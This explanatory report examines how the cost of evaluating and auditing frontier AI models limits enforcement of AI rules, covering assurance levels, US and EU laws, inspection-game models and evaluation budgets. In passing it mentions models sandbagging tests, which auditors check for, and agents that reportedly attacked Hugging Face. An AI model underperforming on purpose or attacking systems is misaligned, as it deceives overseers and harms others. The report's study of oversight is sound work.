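# The cost of evaluating and auditing AI systems as a limit on enforcing AI rules

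## How compliance with AI rules is checked

Since 2024, governments in Europe and the United States have written rules for the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. The rules require these companies to look for dangerous abilities in their models, keep safeguards in place and report accidents. To enforce the rules, someone must be able to find out whether a company has followed them. A laboratory can check a toaster by buying one and testing it, but a frontier model runs on the developer's own computers, changes every few weeks and behaves differently depending on the software around it. An outsider who wants to check one needs computing power, specialists, and either the developer's cooperation or the legal power to proceed without it.

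An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. An audit is an outside check of a developer's systems, practices or claims against a standard, and it may include evaluations. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a developer keeps many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners, variants for single customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An evaluator can correctly show that the flagship model is well controlled while the company has a riskier model elsewhere. Settings can also change after a test. If an engineer loosens a filter the following week, the result no longer describes what customers use.

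### One rule, from test to sanction

A simple AI rule might forbid releasing a model that can break into well-defended computer networks without human help unless it has a filter that blocks requests for such attacks.

The checker first has to establish whether the model can break into computer networks. An evaluator has the model attempt a series of break-ins on practice networks, usually with a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. The evaluator turns off the model's safety filter to learn what the model could do if the filter failed. Getting a model to show the most it can do takes skill, and evaluators call this elicitation. Too little effort, time or compute leads to under-elicitation, where the result is below the model's real ability. If the model fails the test, it may lack the ability or the evaluator may have given up too soon, and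 the evaluator can't tell which from the score alone.

The evaluator then turns to Y, switching the filter on, trying to get around it, and confirming that the version under test is the one customers receive. An auditor compares the resulting scores with the rule, reads the release records, asks staff about who approved the release and on what evidence, and writes a finding. Brundage and colleagues propose letting the developer correct factual errors at this stage but not negotiate the conclusion.

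A regulator or a court must decide that a finding proves a violation before imposing the penalty (F), which is whatever the developer loses when a violation comes to light. The developer may well dispute the finding's validity (the degree to which a test result supports the conclusion drawn from it) by arguing that beating practice networks proves little about real ones.

Audits can miss real violations and report false ones. The detection rate (s) is the chance that an audit finds an existing violation, and the false alarm rate (f) is the chance that it reports a violation when there is none. The audit probability (p) is the chance that a given developer, model or claim is audited in a given period. If a regulator audits half of all releases and each audit detects 60% of violations, a developer that breaks the rule has a 30% chance of being caught, before any legal challenge to the finding.

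This example involves two costs. The compliance cost (g) is what the developer spends or gives up to follow the rule, including engineers to build the filter, computing power to run it on every request, customers who leave because it blocks too much, and weeks of delay. The developer saves that money by breaking the rule. The checking cost (c) is what the regulator, institute or auditor spends to find out whether the developer follows the rule. Either cost can change without the other. A better filter design may halve g without changing c, because the auditor still needs the same weeks with the model. Similarly, a cheaper test lowers c but doesn't reduce g. If the developer pays the auditor's invoice, c remains but comes out of the developer's budget.

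### Compute, expert labour and access

Most of the compute in an evaluation is inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained model. Developers usually charge for it by the token, which is often a short word or part of one. Asking a model a single question costs very little, but running hundreds of long tasks with many attempts at each costs much more, and a person or another model then has to read the output.

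The best public figure for the cost of checking an AI system's conduct comes from an investigation after an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that act on their own with software tools, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, investigated what the agents had done. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the inquiry took six days instead of the planned two and used roughly $400,000 in OpenAI credits, with an OpenAI model reading the record of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages. OpenAI gave METR the credits free, so the company under investigation bore the compute cost as well as supplying the tool. The computing presumably cost OpenAI less than the face value of the credits.

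Expert labour is harder to donate. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues list the skills that a proper assessment needs, from cybersecurity and privacy to mental health and physical safety. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that they also say auditors should study the incentives inside the company as well as the technology. Safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, pay such experts from public budgets. The main ones are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Third-party assessors, which are independent of both government and the developer, pay their own staff but commonly sign contracts with the companies they examine. The developer's engineers also have to spend time answering questions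 and keeping test versions running.

Assessors need access, which money alone cannot secure. With black-box access, an assessor sends the model inputs and reads its outputs. White-box access also lets the assessor examine the model's internals, including its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An audit of the company further requires incident reports, minutes, records of how the company used its chips, and interviews with staff. Granting this access takes up the developer's staff time and risks leaking trade secrets, and the developer decides whether to grant it. According to Brundage and colleagues, access is currently arranged through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and these let developers influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators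 admit to watching their words because they hope the companies will invite them again.

### Four depths of audit

The amount of each input an audit needs depends on how much the auditor relies on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues describe this reliance with a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Length of engagement | Access | Rough cost | Feasible when (estimate of January 2026) |
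|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box, plus some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of key systems, logs, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box, any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with prompt investment |
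| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, including physical sites and hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with prompt investment |

At AAL-1, a small team examines one system. The team runs its own tests for dangerous capabilities, makes a limited attempt to break the safeguards, reads the material the company provides and talks to key staff. It mostly accepts the company's statements without verifying them. Under the example rule, the team would catch a model that shows X in standard tests, but would miss one that shows X only after sophisticated elicitation, or a second model that nobody had mentioned.

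At AAL-2, the auditor has to gather evidence first-hand. It repeats a sample of the company's internal evaluations to see whether staff ran them as described, and tests for sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability in a test. It also compares release checklists and decision records with employees' accounts, and checks that the audited model matches the deployed one. These checks are enough to expose careless work and cherry-picked results, but a company that set out to deceive could still pass, because the auditor assumes that the sampled areas are typical of the rest. The recommendations for this level also include greater independence, with a waiting period for people who move between auditor and developer.

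At AAL-3, a lead auditor stays for years and brings in specialist subcontractors. The auditor may examine any system or decision, and follows large training runs and releases as they happen. Compute accounting, a running record of what the company's chips were doing, should reveal an undisclosed training run. Someone other than the company must pay the auditor.

Under AAL-4, auditors assume the company is trying to cheat. Several teams with no ties to one another make unannounced inspections, and engineers take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues borrow the standard from arms control and think a US–China agreement on AI safety might one day need it.

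The dollar figures deserve little weight, because the paper offers them "loosely" and "with very high uncertainty", and several of its co-authors work for organisations that do this kind of testing, including METR and Apollo Research. The feasibility ratings are more informative. The authors considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible as of January 2026, so the deepest audits were limited by missing techniques more than by price. They proposed AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. If AAL-1 and AAL-2 are the realistic range, today's auditors are poorly equipped to police rules that a developer can break by hiding something.

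### The rules that rely on checking in December 2026

The European Union has the most direct powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and fine the provider. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a risk.

American states rely more on private auditors. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

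California has so far regulated AI auditors without requiring developers to get audits. Its 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, requires certain developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 creates a voluntary credential for "independent verification organizations", which a state agency will certify. AB 1405 requires auditors who check an AI system's controls for compliance with state law to register with the state from 2029. It also bars auditors from reviewing their own earlier work and requires them to keep their reports for at least ten years. Neither law requires a developer to get an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, though having one can reduce a developer's legal liability for harm.

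Nine days later Newsom issued an executive order that moved some of these deadlines forward by about a year and called in a group of experts. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists what they had to consider, including whether frontier companies should have to host a verification organisation on site. The state's Government Operations Agency consulted the four experts and published its report on 18 November. As the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out, the agency recommends that:

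- the state, and not the companies, set baseline safety standards
- independent testing and verification become compulsory through training, development and deployment
- officials be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- the state have power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes proposals to license auditors, revoke the licenses of those who lack independence or skill, and consider having officials assign auditors to companies. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. Another suggested measure is a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, with the proceeds going to CalCompute, a public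 cloud project meant to widen access to AI. The surcharge would make each audit more expensive and does not appear to fund any computing power for auditors.

Newsom's AI safety recommendations are not law. California legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly once he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

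In Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would make independent audits a national requirement for the largest developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, introduced it on 23 July with the Democrat Lori Trahan among the co-sponsors, and its duties grow with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for this model of oversight, says the bill sets one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and licenses competing verifiers to judge whether a company meets it. That test is much looser than the rule about X and Y, because an auditor can establish whether a filter exists and works, but two competent auditors may disagree about whether a company's precautions are "adequate". A spokesperson told CBS News that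 OpenAI supports the audit requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

The bill has not passed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Trahan is reworking it and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add audits of recursive self-improvement. Democrats won both chambers in November. Bills lapse when a Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill in the new one.

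On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord under which the companies are to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. The Associated Press described it in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is a public promise, so a company that ignored it would not be breaking the law.

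### The question and five answers

Does the cost of checking compliance keep regulators from enforcing AI rules? Would cheaper checks make those rules enforceable in cases where cheaper compliance would not?

- Checking cost: regulators cannot afford to look often enough or hard enough, so developers can break rules unseen.
- Validity: the tests do not support the conclusions that enforcement needs, and a bigger budget buys more of the same tests.
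- Access and legal powers: checkers cannot see what matters unless the developer agrees or the law compels it.
- Penalties: a few audits are enough if a developer caught breaking a rule loses far more than it saved.
- Who pays: developers can easily afford the audits, provided they do not choose or control the auditor.

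## The case that the cost of checking makes rules unenforceable

The claim that regulators cannot afford to check AI systems comes mostly from people who test AI models or study how others test them. Hugging Face's article *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) calls the price of testing an "accountability barrier". It says academics, journalists and safety institutes "now hit the budget constraint before the technical one" when they try to evaluate the most capable agents independently. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, describes a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which a model has to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, Canal said, he would have to buy information about such flaws from the people who trade in them. One flaw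 can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price.

Not every evaluator considers cost the main problem. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that expensive tests, short testing windows and limited access all feel "downstream" of companies letting testers in voluntarily.

A more general argument is that a company takes the threat of an inspection seriously only if it expects the regulator to carry it out, and the regulator will do so only if the inspection is worth the cost. If it isn't, the company can ignore the rule, even when complying would be cheap. On this view, spending money on making tests cheaper helps enforcement more than spending it on making safeguards cheaper.

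### The inspection game

Game theorists worked on this problem during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to monitor their arms control agreements (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, *Inspection and crime prevention*, 2013). In the basic model, called the inspection game, one player chooses whether to break a rule and another chooses whether to inspect, without either knowing the other's choice.

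The players in this game are a developer and a regulator. A developer that violates the rule saves the compliance cost g, but pays the penalty F if the regulator catches it. An inspection costs the regulator c and has probability s of finding a violation if there is one. Catching a violation is worth B to the regulator, which might include the harm it prevents, the credit it gets and the warning to other companies. The table gives each side's average result, compared with when the developer complies and the regulator doesn't inspect.

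| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer violates | Developer: g − sF; regulator: sB − c | Developer: g; regulator: 0 |
| Developer complies | Developer: 0; regulator: −c | Developer: 0; regulator: 0 |

Suppose an inspection is worth its cost against a known violator (c is below sB), and a developer certain to be inspected would lose by violating (g is below sF). Then no fixed pair of choices is stable. If the regulator always inspects, the developer complies. Once the developer always complies, the regulator stops inspecting to save the cost. The developer then violates again, and the regulator resumes inspecting.

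The game settles only when both sides behave unpredictably, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing. Game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium. Let p be the audit probability and q the share of releases that violate the rule. Violating brings the developer g for certain and costs it F with probability ps, so the developer is indifferent when g = psF. For the regulator, an inspection costs c for certain and brings B with probability qs, so it is indifferent when c = qsB. Rearranging gives:

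- audit probability: p = g/(sF)
- violation rate: q = c/(sB)

The violation rate depends on the regulator's costs and rewards, because violations have to be just common enough to make inspecting worthwhile. If they were rarer, inspections would lose money, the regulator would cut back, and violations would rise again. The developer's gain and penalty determine how often the regulator inspects, but they do not affect the violation rate.

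The outcome is simpler when either condition fails. When c exceeds sB, the agency loses money by inspecting even a developer that is certain to violate. Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, proves that the agency then never inspects and the company spends nothing on compliance, whatever fines the law sets. When g exceeds sF, the developer violates even if it knows it will be inspected, and treats the penalty as a cost of doing business.

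### A worked example

Suppose an inspection costs $2 million and detects half of all violations, and each detection is worth $20 million to the regulator. The developer saves $10 million by violating and loses $100 million if caught. The violation rate is then 2/(0.5 × 20), or 20%, and the audit probability is 10/(0.5 × 100), also 20%.

| Change from the starting values | Audit probability | Violation rate |
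|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| Checking cost halves to $1 million | 20% | 10% |
| Compliance cost halves to $5 million | 10% | 20% |
| Penalty doubles to $200 million | 10% | 20% |
| Value of a catch doubles to $40 million | 20% | 10% |
| Detection rate halves to 25% | 40% | 40% |
| Checking cost and detection rate both halve | 40% | 20% |
| Checking cost rises to $12 million | 0% | 100% |

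If ten developers each release one model a year, the starting values imply two violations a year and two audits, which cost the regulator $4 million. The regulator catches a violator about once in five years. Halving the checking cost saves the regulator $2 million a year and prevents one of the two violations. Halving the compliance cost instead saves the same amount, because the regulator does one audit rather than two, but both violations still happen.

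A cheaper audit helps only if it lowers c/s, the cost of an audit divided by its chance of finding a violation. An audit that costs half as much but catches half as many violations leaves the violation rate at 20% and doubles the number of audits.

False alarms raise the violation rate further. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same game to one AI model that checks another's answers, and penalizes the checking model for each wrong accusation. A regulator can be modeled the same way. If one in ten audits of a compliant developer ends in a false accusation, and each false accusation costs the regulator $10 million in court and in lost credibility, the violation rate in the example rises from 20% to about 27%.

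### Tsebelis and the speeding driver

The political scientist George Tsebelis made this result famous with an example about traffic police. Tsebelis (1989) argues in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* that people who expect heavier fines to reduce speeding treat the chance of being caught like the chance of rain, which stays the same whether or not anyone carries an umbrella. But police officers notice when drivers slow down, and they turn to other work. He called this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who discovers that he is not alone on his island.

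Raising the fine reduces speeding in the short run. The police then have less reason to patrol, so they patrol less, and drivers speed as often as before. Tsebelis proved the same for policies that reward people for obeying the law, which include making compliance cheaper. He also extended the argument to regulated industries and concluded that changing fines leaves companies' behaviour unchanged in equilibrium. In his view, anyone who wants fewer violations should change the monitoring agency's payoffs. For AI rules, that means making inspections cheaper or more accurate, or rewarding the regulator more for catching violations.

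He had little empirical support. He cited a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found no firm evidence that heavier penalties deter crime, and treated that lack of evidence as indirect support for his theory. But poor data or a modest deterrent effect would produce the same finding.

### The replies

In Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), *Crime and Punishment*, William Bianco objected that Tsebelis's game is played once, while police and the public meet repeatedly, and Peter Ordeshook questioned whether two players were enough. Both objections matter for AI, where a regulator deals with the same few developers for years and can build a reputation for following through. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in another article called *Crime and Punishment*, found that Tsebelis's result holds in only some versions of the game, depending on how the players are linked.

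Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992) made the most damaging reply in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, showing that Tsebelis's result fails if the enforcer moves first. Even when both sides move at once, the result holds only if they choose among a few separate options and the changes in payoffs are small. AI developers can often comply partially, for example by making a filter slightly looser or spending three weeks on a test that should have taken five. In such cases, penalties and compliance costs do affect how fully they comply.

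Franckx tried to settle the dispute with a model in which a company chooses among several levels of spending on compliance. He found that the schedule of fines determines which levels the company considers, so a big enough change in the fines can change its conduct. In his mixed equilibria, the company switches between two levels, and how often it picks each one depends only on the cost and benefit of inspecting. Tsebelis's result therefore holds for small changes, but the worked example's conclusion that halving g has no effect may not hold if compliance costs fall drastically.

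Evidence on how people behave also weakens the result. In *Does Punishment Matter?*, Pradiptyo (2007) used empirical studies of crime to rebuild the payoffs and found that harsher punishment and rewards for people with no criminal record may both reduce offending. Tsebelis's theorems rule out both effects in equilibrium.

*Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) models limited numbers of citizens and inspectors who tend to adopt whatever has worked, with some randomness. High penalties suppress crime in this model, but when inspectors are extremely rare compared with citizens, neither the penalty nor the gain from crime matters. The outcome then depends on how the initial crime rate compares with the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for a catch. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so even a small agency is not rare in the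 sense that the model requires. The result therefore supports the cost argument less well than it would if AI regulation resembled street policing.

Tsebelis also assumes that the police gain nothing from a bigger fine. In the version of the game that Kolokoltsov and colleagues use, the inspector keeps the fine and suffers a loss equal to the violator's gain whenever a violation escapes, so catching a violation is worth g + F to the inspector. Higher fines then reduce violations directly. With the numbers above, the violation rate would be 3.6% instead of 20%. Halving the compliance cost would raise it to 3.8%, because the inspector would lose less from an undetected violation. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) also counts fines as income for the regulator, in a model of rules that require companies to remove people's data from trained models. An agency funded by its fines has an additional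 reason to inspect, compared with one that receives a fixed grant.

### When following the rule costs nothing

If g is zero, the developer has no reason to violate and complies without any audits. In Agarwal and colleagues' version, too, good behaviour without inspection is stable only if misbehaving gains nothing. Taken literally, the game therefore implies an odd jump in the violation rate, from zero to 20%, when the cost of compliance rises from zero to one dollar.

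The jump arises because the model treats all developers as identical. In reality, some would follow a safety rule for the sake of their customers, their staff or their own convictions if compliance were cheap enough. Suppose nine developers out of ten would do so even without enforcement, and the regulator can't tell which one would not. Auditing a random developer then brings an average return of 0.1 × 0.5 × $20 million, or $1 million, which is less than the $2 million the audit costs. The regulator stops auditing, and the tenth developer violates the rule freely. Cheaper compliance has reduced the violation rate from 20% to 10%, but it has also ended enforcement against the developers that still break the rule.

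Cheaper compliance also reduces violations at the other extreme, where complying costs more than the average penalty. In the example, that penalty is $50 million, so a developer that would lose $60 million by holding back a model will violate the rule even if an audit is certain. If the loss falls to $40 million, the threat of an audit deters some violations, and the violation rate drops from 100% to 20%. The claim that cheaper compliance does nothing for enforcement holds only between these extremes.

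### Whether a regulator can bind itself

The analysis so far assumes that the regulator decides about each inspection as it comes. If it could commit to inspecting at a set rate, the result would change. In the example, if the regulator audits 21% of releases, the average penalty for violating is $10.5 million, which exceeds the $10 million gain, so every developer complies. Game theorists call this leadership, and the survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats it as a natural part of the subject. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) adds that an inspector with a fixed number of visits deters violations only while some visits remain. An institute that spends its annual budget by October would therefore have no deterrent effect for the rest of the year.

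Tsebelis claimed that his result holds even when the police move first, because if they patrol more than the equilibrium rate, drivers stop speeding and the police then want to patrol less. But that assumes the police break their promise. In Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's model, the police announce a policy and stick to it, even when they would rather not patrol. Keeping such a promise is hard in practice, because audits that work find almost no violations, and a finance ministry will eventually ask why it is paying for them.

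AI laws differ in how firmly they commit to audits in advance. The EU AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model, and the Commission can weigh the cost each time. Illinois comes closer to a binding commitment by requiring annual audits from 2028. But a fixed schedule doesn't determine how thorough each audit is. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes this point about India's data protection rules, which require yearly independent audits of the most significant companies that handle personal data. In its example, an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots 80% of the faults in those it checks, so the chance of finding any given fault is 32% in one audit and about 69% over three years.

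In the worked example, an audit that is certain to happen every year deters violations only if it catches more than g/F, or 10%, of them. An audit too cheap to reach that level would not deter violations, even if it took place on schedule. Under a binding schedule, cost therefore limits how thorough audits are rather than how many take place.

### What would have to be true

The game alone cannot show that cost limits AI enforcement. If catching a violation prevents a $1 billion disaster, a $2 million audit is well worth its price, and the predicted violation rate falls to 0.4%. Proponents of the cost argument have to add that regulators can spend only what a legislature gives them, however much harm their audits would prevent.

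If the regulator in the example has $3 million a year for its ten developers, it can audit only 15% of releases. It needs to audit 20%, so every developer breaks the rules. Halving the cost of checking would let it audit up to 30%, which is enough. Halving the cost of compliance would also work, because the regulator would then need to audit only 10%. If catching a violation is worth $1 billion, either change cuts the violation rate from 100% to below half a percent. A tight budget is the best reason to think that cost blocks enforcement, but it also weakens the claim that only cheaper checking would help.

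The view therefore holds only if audits deep enough to be useful are expensive relative to what regulators and institutes can spend. Hugging Face documents the price of tests in detail, but it compares the price of one test to a graduate student's yearly travel budget, which is less than governments can spend.

The argument also depends on cheap checks being poor, since a regulator with a cheap and accurate test would use it. The article compares the usual practice of running a test once and reporting the score to "crash-testing one car in perfect weather". Repeating the test makes the result more reliable but multiplies the cost.

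Finally, the argument offers a remedy only if good checks can become cheaper. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* claims that automated checks can raise the detection rate at almost no extra cost per audit. That claim is about controls on personal data, and a model's ability to break into a network is harder to check automatically. Researchers have cut the cost of question-and-answer tests far more than the cost of tests in which a model works through long tasks, where dangerous abilities are more likely to show up.

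## What it costs to run an evaluation

Tests in which a model works through long tasks are expensive because the charge for using the model is the product of four numbers:

model use = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

The tester also pays for building the test, the machines it runs on, and grading. Many tests need a human baseline, in which people attempt the same tasks so that their scores can be compared with the model's.

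*CFAgentBench* (2026) is a small test of AI agents that handle construction companies' finances. It has 40 tasks, which each model attempts five times. The 200 attempts use about 9.9 million input tokens (text the model reads) and 0.3 million output tokens (text it writes). At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, this costs $57, which matches the paper's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. About 97% of the tokens are input because the software running the model sends it the whole record of its work so far at every step. Doubling the number of steps can therefore nearly quadruple the input, though the cost may rise less because developers usually give a discount on text the model has already processed.

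A regulator investigating an AI model has to run that model, at a price set by the company under investigation. In *EarthVerse* (2026), which tests models on earth science and natural hazards, a run of Claude Fable 5 cost $3,272 and a run of DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $44. The DeepSeek model used 2.4 times as many tokens per task, but each token cost less than a hundredth as much. It scored 74, compared with 85 for Fable. A business might well accept the lower score to save money, but a regulator investigating Fable cannot test DeepSeek instead.

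### A budget for one model

Suppose a safety institute wants to know whether a new model can break into well-defended networks, and whether the model's filter prevents this. The institute has the model attempt each of 200 tasks ten times. We assume the token prices of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), by the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis, lists these as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. OpenAI charges 90% less for text the model re-reads and 25% more for new text that it stores. If an average attempt re-reads 3 million tokens ($3), takes in 200,000 new ones ($2.50) and writes 50,000 ($2.50), it costs $8. Artificial Analysis measured a similar cost, $7.09, for an average coding task with Astra. The other quantities below are illustrative, with specialists at $100 an hour.

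| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First pass, filter off | 200 tasks × 10 attempts × $8 | $16,000 |
| Second pass, filter on | 200 × 10 × $8 | $16,000 |
| Two more passes with other scaffolds | 2 × 200 × 10 × $8 | $32,000 |
| Grading by another model | 8,000 attempts × $1 | $8,000 |
| Machines for the practice networks | 8,000 attempts × $2 | $16,000 |
| Specialists reading a sample of the records | 400 hours × $100 | $40,000 |
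| Human baseline | 50 tasks × 3 people × 8 hours × $100 | $120,000 |
| Building new tasks | 40 tasks × 40 hours × $100 | $160,000 |
| Total | | $408,000 |

Model use costs $64,000, or 16% of the total, and people's time costs $320,000. If the institute can reuse the tasks and the human baseline, testing a second model costs $128,000.

These proportions depend heavily on the spending limit the institute sets for each attempt. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, allows up to $300 and 72 hours per problem in its test on unsolved mathematics problems. At $300 each, the 8,000 attempts in the example would cost $2.4 million, and model use would make up 87% of the budget. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a standard run with Astra cost roughly $20,000 and solved 2 of the 68 problems. All attempts with Astra, including many with larger allowances, cost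 over $220,000 in total and solved five.

### Published prices

Hugging Face collected prices for running many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. Most of its figures for agents come from models released in 2024 and 2025. The table lists four of these figures alongside prices for 2026 models, including one from Artificial Analysis (2026), whose Intelligence Index combines several tests into one score.

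| Test | What the price covers | Model | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Questions for a general-purpose assistant, once | o3 | Up to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning contests, once | o1-preview | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproducing 20 research papers, once | o1 | About $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 21,730 attempts on 9 benchmarks | 9 models | About $40,000 |
| EarthVerse | All tasks, once | Claude Fable 5 (2026) | $3,272 |
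| Intelligence Index | All its tests | Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | About $4,800 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 unsolved problems, once | GPT-6 Astra (2026) | About $20,000 |

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000 to run, or less than $2 per attempt. An independent reproduction cost $46,000. But the leaderboard ran each model on each benchmark only once, and running everything eight times would have cost about $320,000. Repeats matter because an agent's results vary from run to run. Hugging Face cites a customer-service test on which success can fall from 60% in a single run to 25% when the agent has to succeed in all eight runs.

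Testers often run each model only once. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, did this, following an earlier test called OSWorld. The paper suggests that OSWorld's makers avoided repeat runs partly because a run could cost thousands of dollars, and partly because they expected results to vary little across more than 300 tasks.

A more expensive evaluation isn't necessarily more thorough. The most expensive GAIA run scored 28.5%, while a different agent scored 57.6% for $1,686. On a set of web-browsing tasks, one combination of model and scaffold reached 40% for $1,577, and another reached 42% for $171. In the inspection game, a poor choice of scaffold raises the checking cost c without raising the detection rate s, and may lower s.

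For some tests, cheaper tokens would reduce only part of the cost. MLE-Bench gives an agent 24 hours on a graphics chip for each of 75 contests, so one run takes 1,800 chip-hours. At $1.50 an hour, that is $2,700, not counting tokens. In PaperBench, the attempts cost about $8,000 and a small model grades them for $1,320. Grading them with the stronger o1 would cost about $16,600, roughly twice as much as the attempts. In *InferenceBench* (2026), where agents try to make AI models run faster, chip time for a full evaluation costs only $48, but the total ranges from about $70 to $1,650 depending on the agent.

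The newest models do not always cost more to test than those in Hugging Face's list. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass with the most expensive of three frontier models costs several hundred dollars on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and over $2,200 on a version with images. Longer tasks cost more. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) puts the average cost per task in its test of extended office work at $17.79 with Claude Opus 5 and $22.30 with Claude Fable 5.

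The effort setting also makes a large difference to the cost. Astra costs $0.82 per task on the Intelligence Index at low effort and $3.26 at maximum effort. An evaluator measuring the most a model can do has to pay for maximum effort.

### The cost of building a test

The published prices leave out most of the work of creating the tests. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), this work began with Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős. He picked the 68 most interesting and difficult problems from 652 that were still open. Each needed a statement precise enough for a computer to check a proof of it. Volunteers and Google DeepMind staff had already written 50 of these statements for a public library. An AI system wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them.

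This preparation makes grading almost free, because a program accepts or rejects each proof. First Proof, a similar project, accepts proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and needed 30 expert referees to judge 39 submissions. Referees would have to repeat that work for every new AI system. Epoch's other test on open problems uses a separate checking program for each problem. These programs take a lot of work to write and can still be wrong. In July 2026, Epoch withdrew two problems because their programs could not reliably recognise a correct solution.

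Human baselines can also cost more than running the model. One pass of RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skills, uses between $140 and $840 of chip time. Human experts made 71 attempts of up to eight hours each, which would cost up to $57,000 at the $100 an hour assumed above.

Cybersecurity tests may cost the most to build, if Chris Canal is right that an undisclosed software flaw sells for $50,000 to $100,000. A test with 20 such flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it, and each flaw would lose much of its value as a test once the software's maker found and fixed it. These prices come from one evaluator's account of a secretive market, and his company's business is building tests. Canal told Axios that one frontier AI company dismissed the problem, saying its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet. That would save the purchase price but would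 mean letting a model look for weaknesses in software that real organisations use.

An institute can spread these costs over many models if the test stays secret and difficult. Once models become too capable for the test or learn the answers from published material, the institute has to pay again.

### Falling prices and rising bills

Over time, the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen fast, yet testing the best available model has become more expensive. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured both trends on three benchmarks: graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and SWE-bench Verified. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest market prices between April 2024 and November 2025. They then estimated how the cost of a run changed over time for models with the same score, using the equation

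log(cost of run) = a + b × performance + d × time

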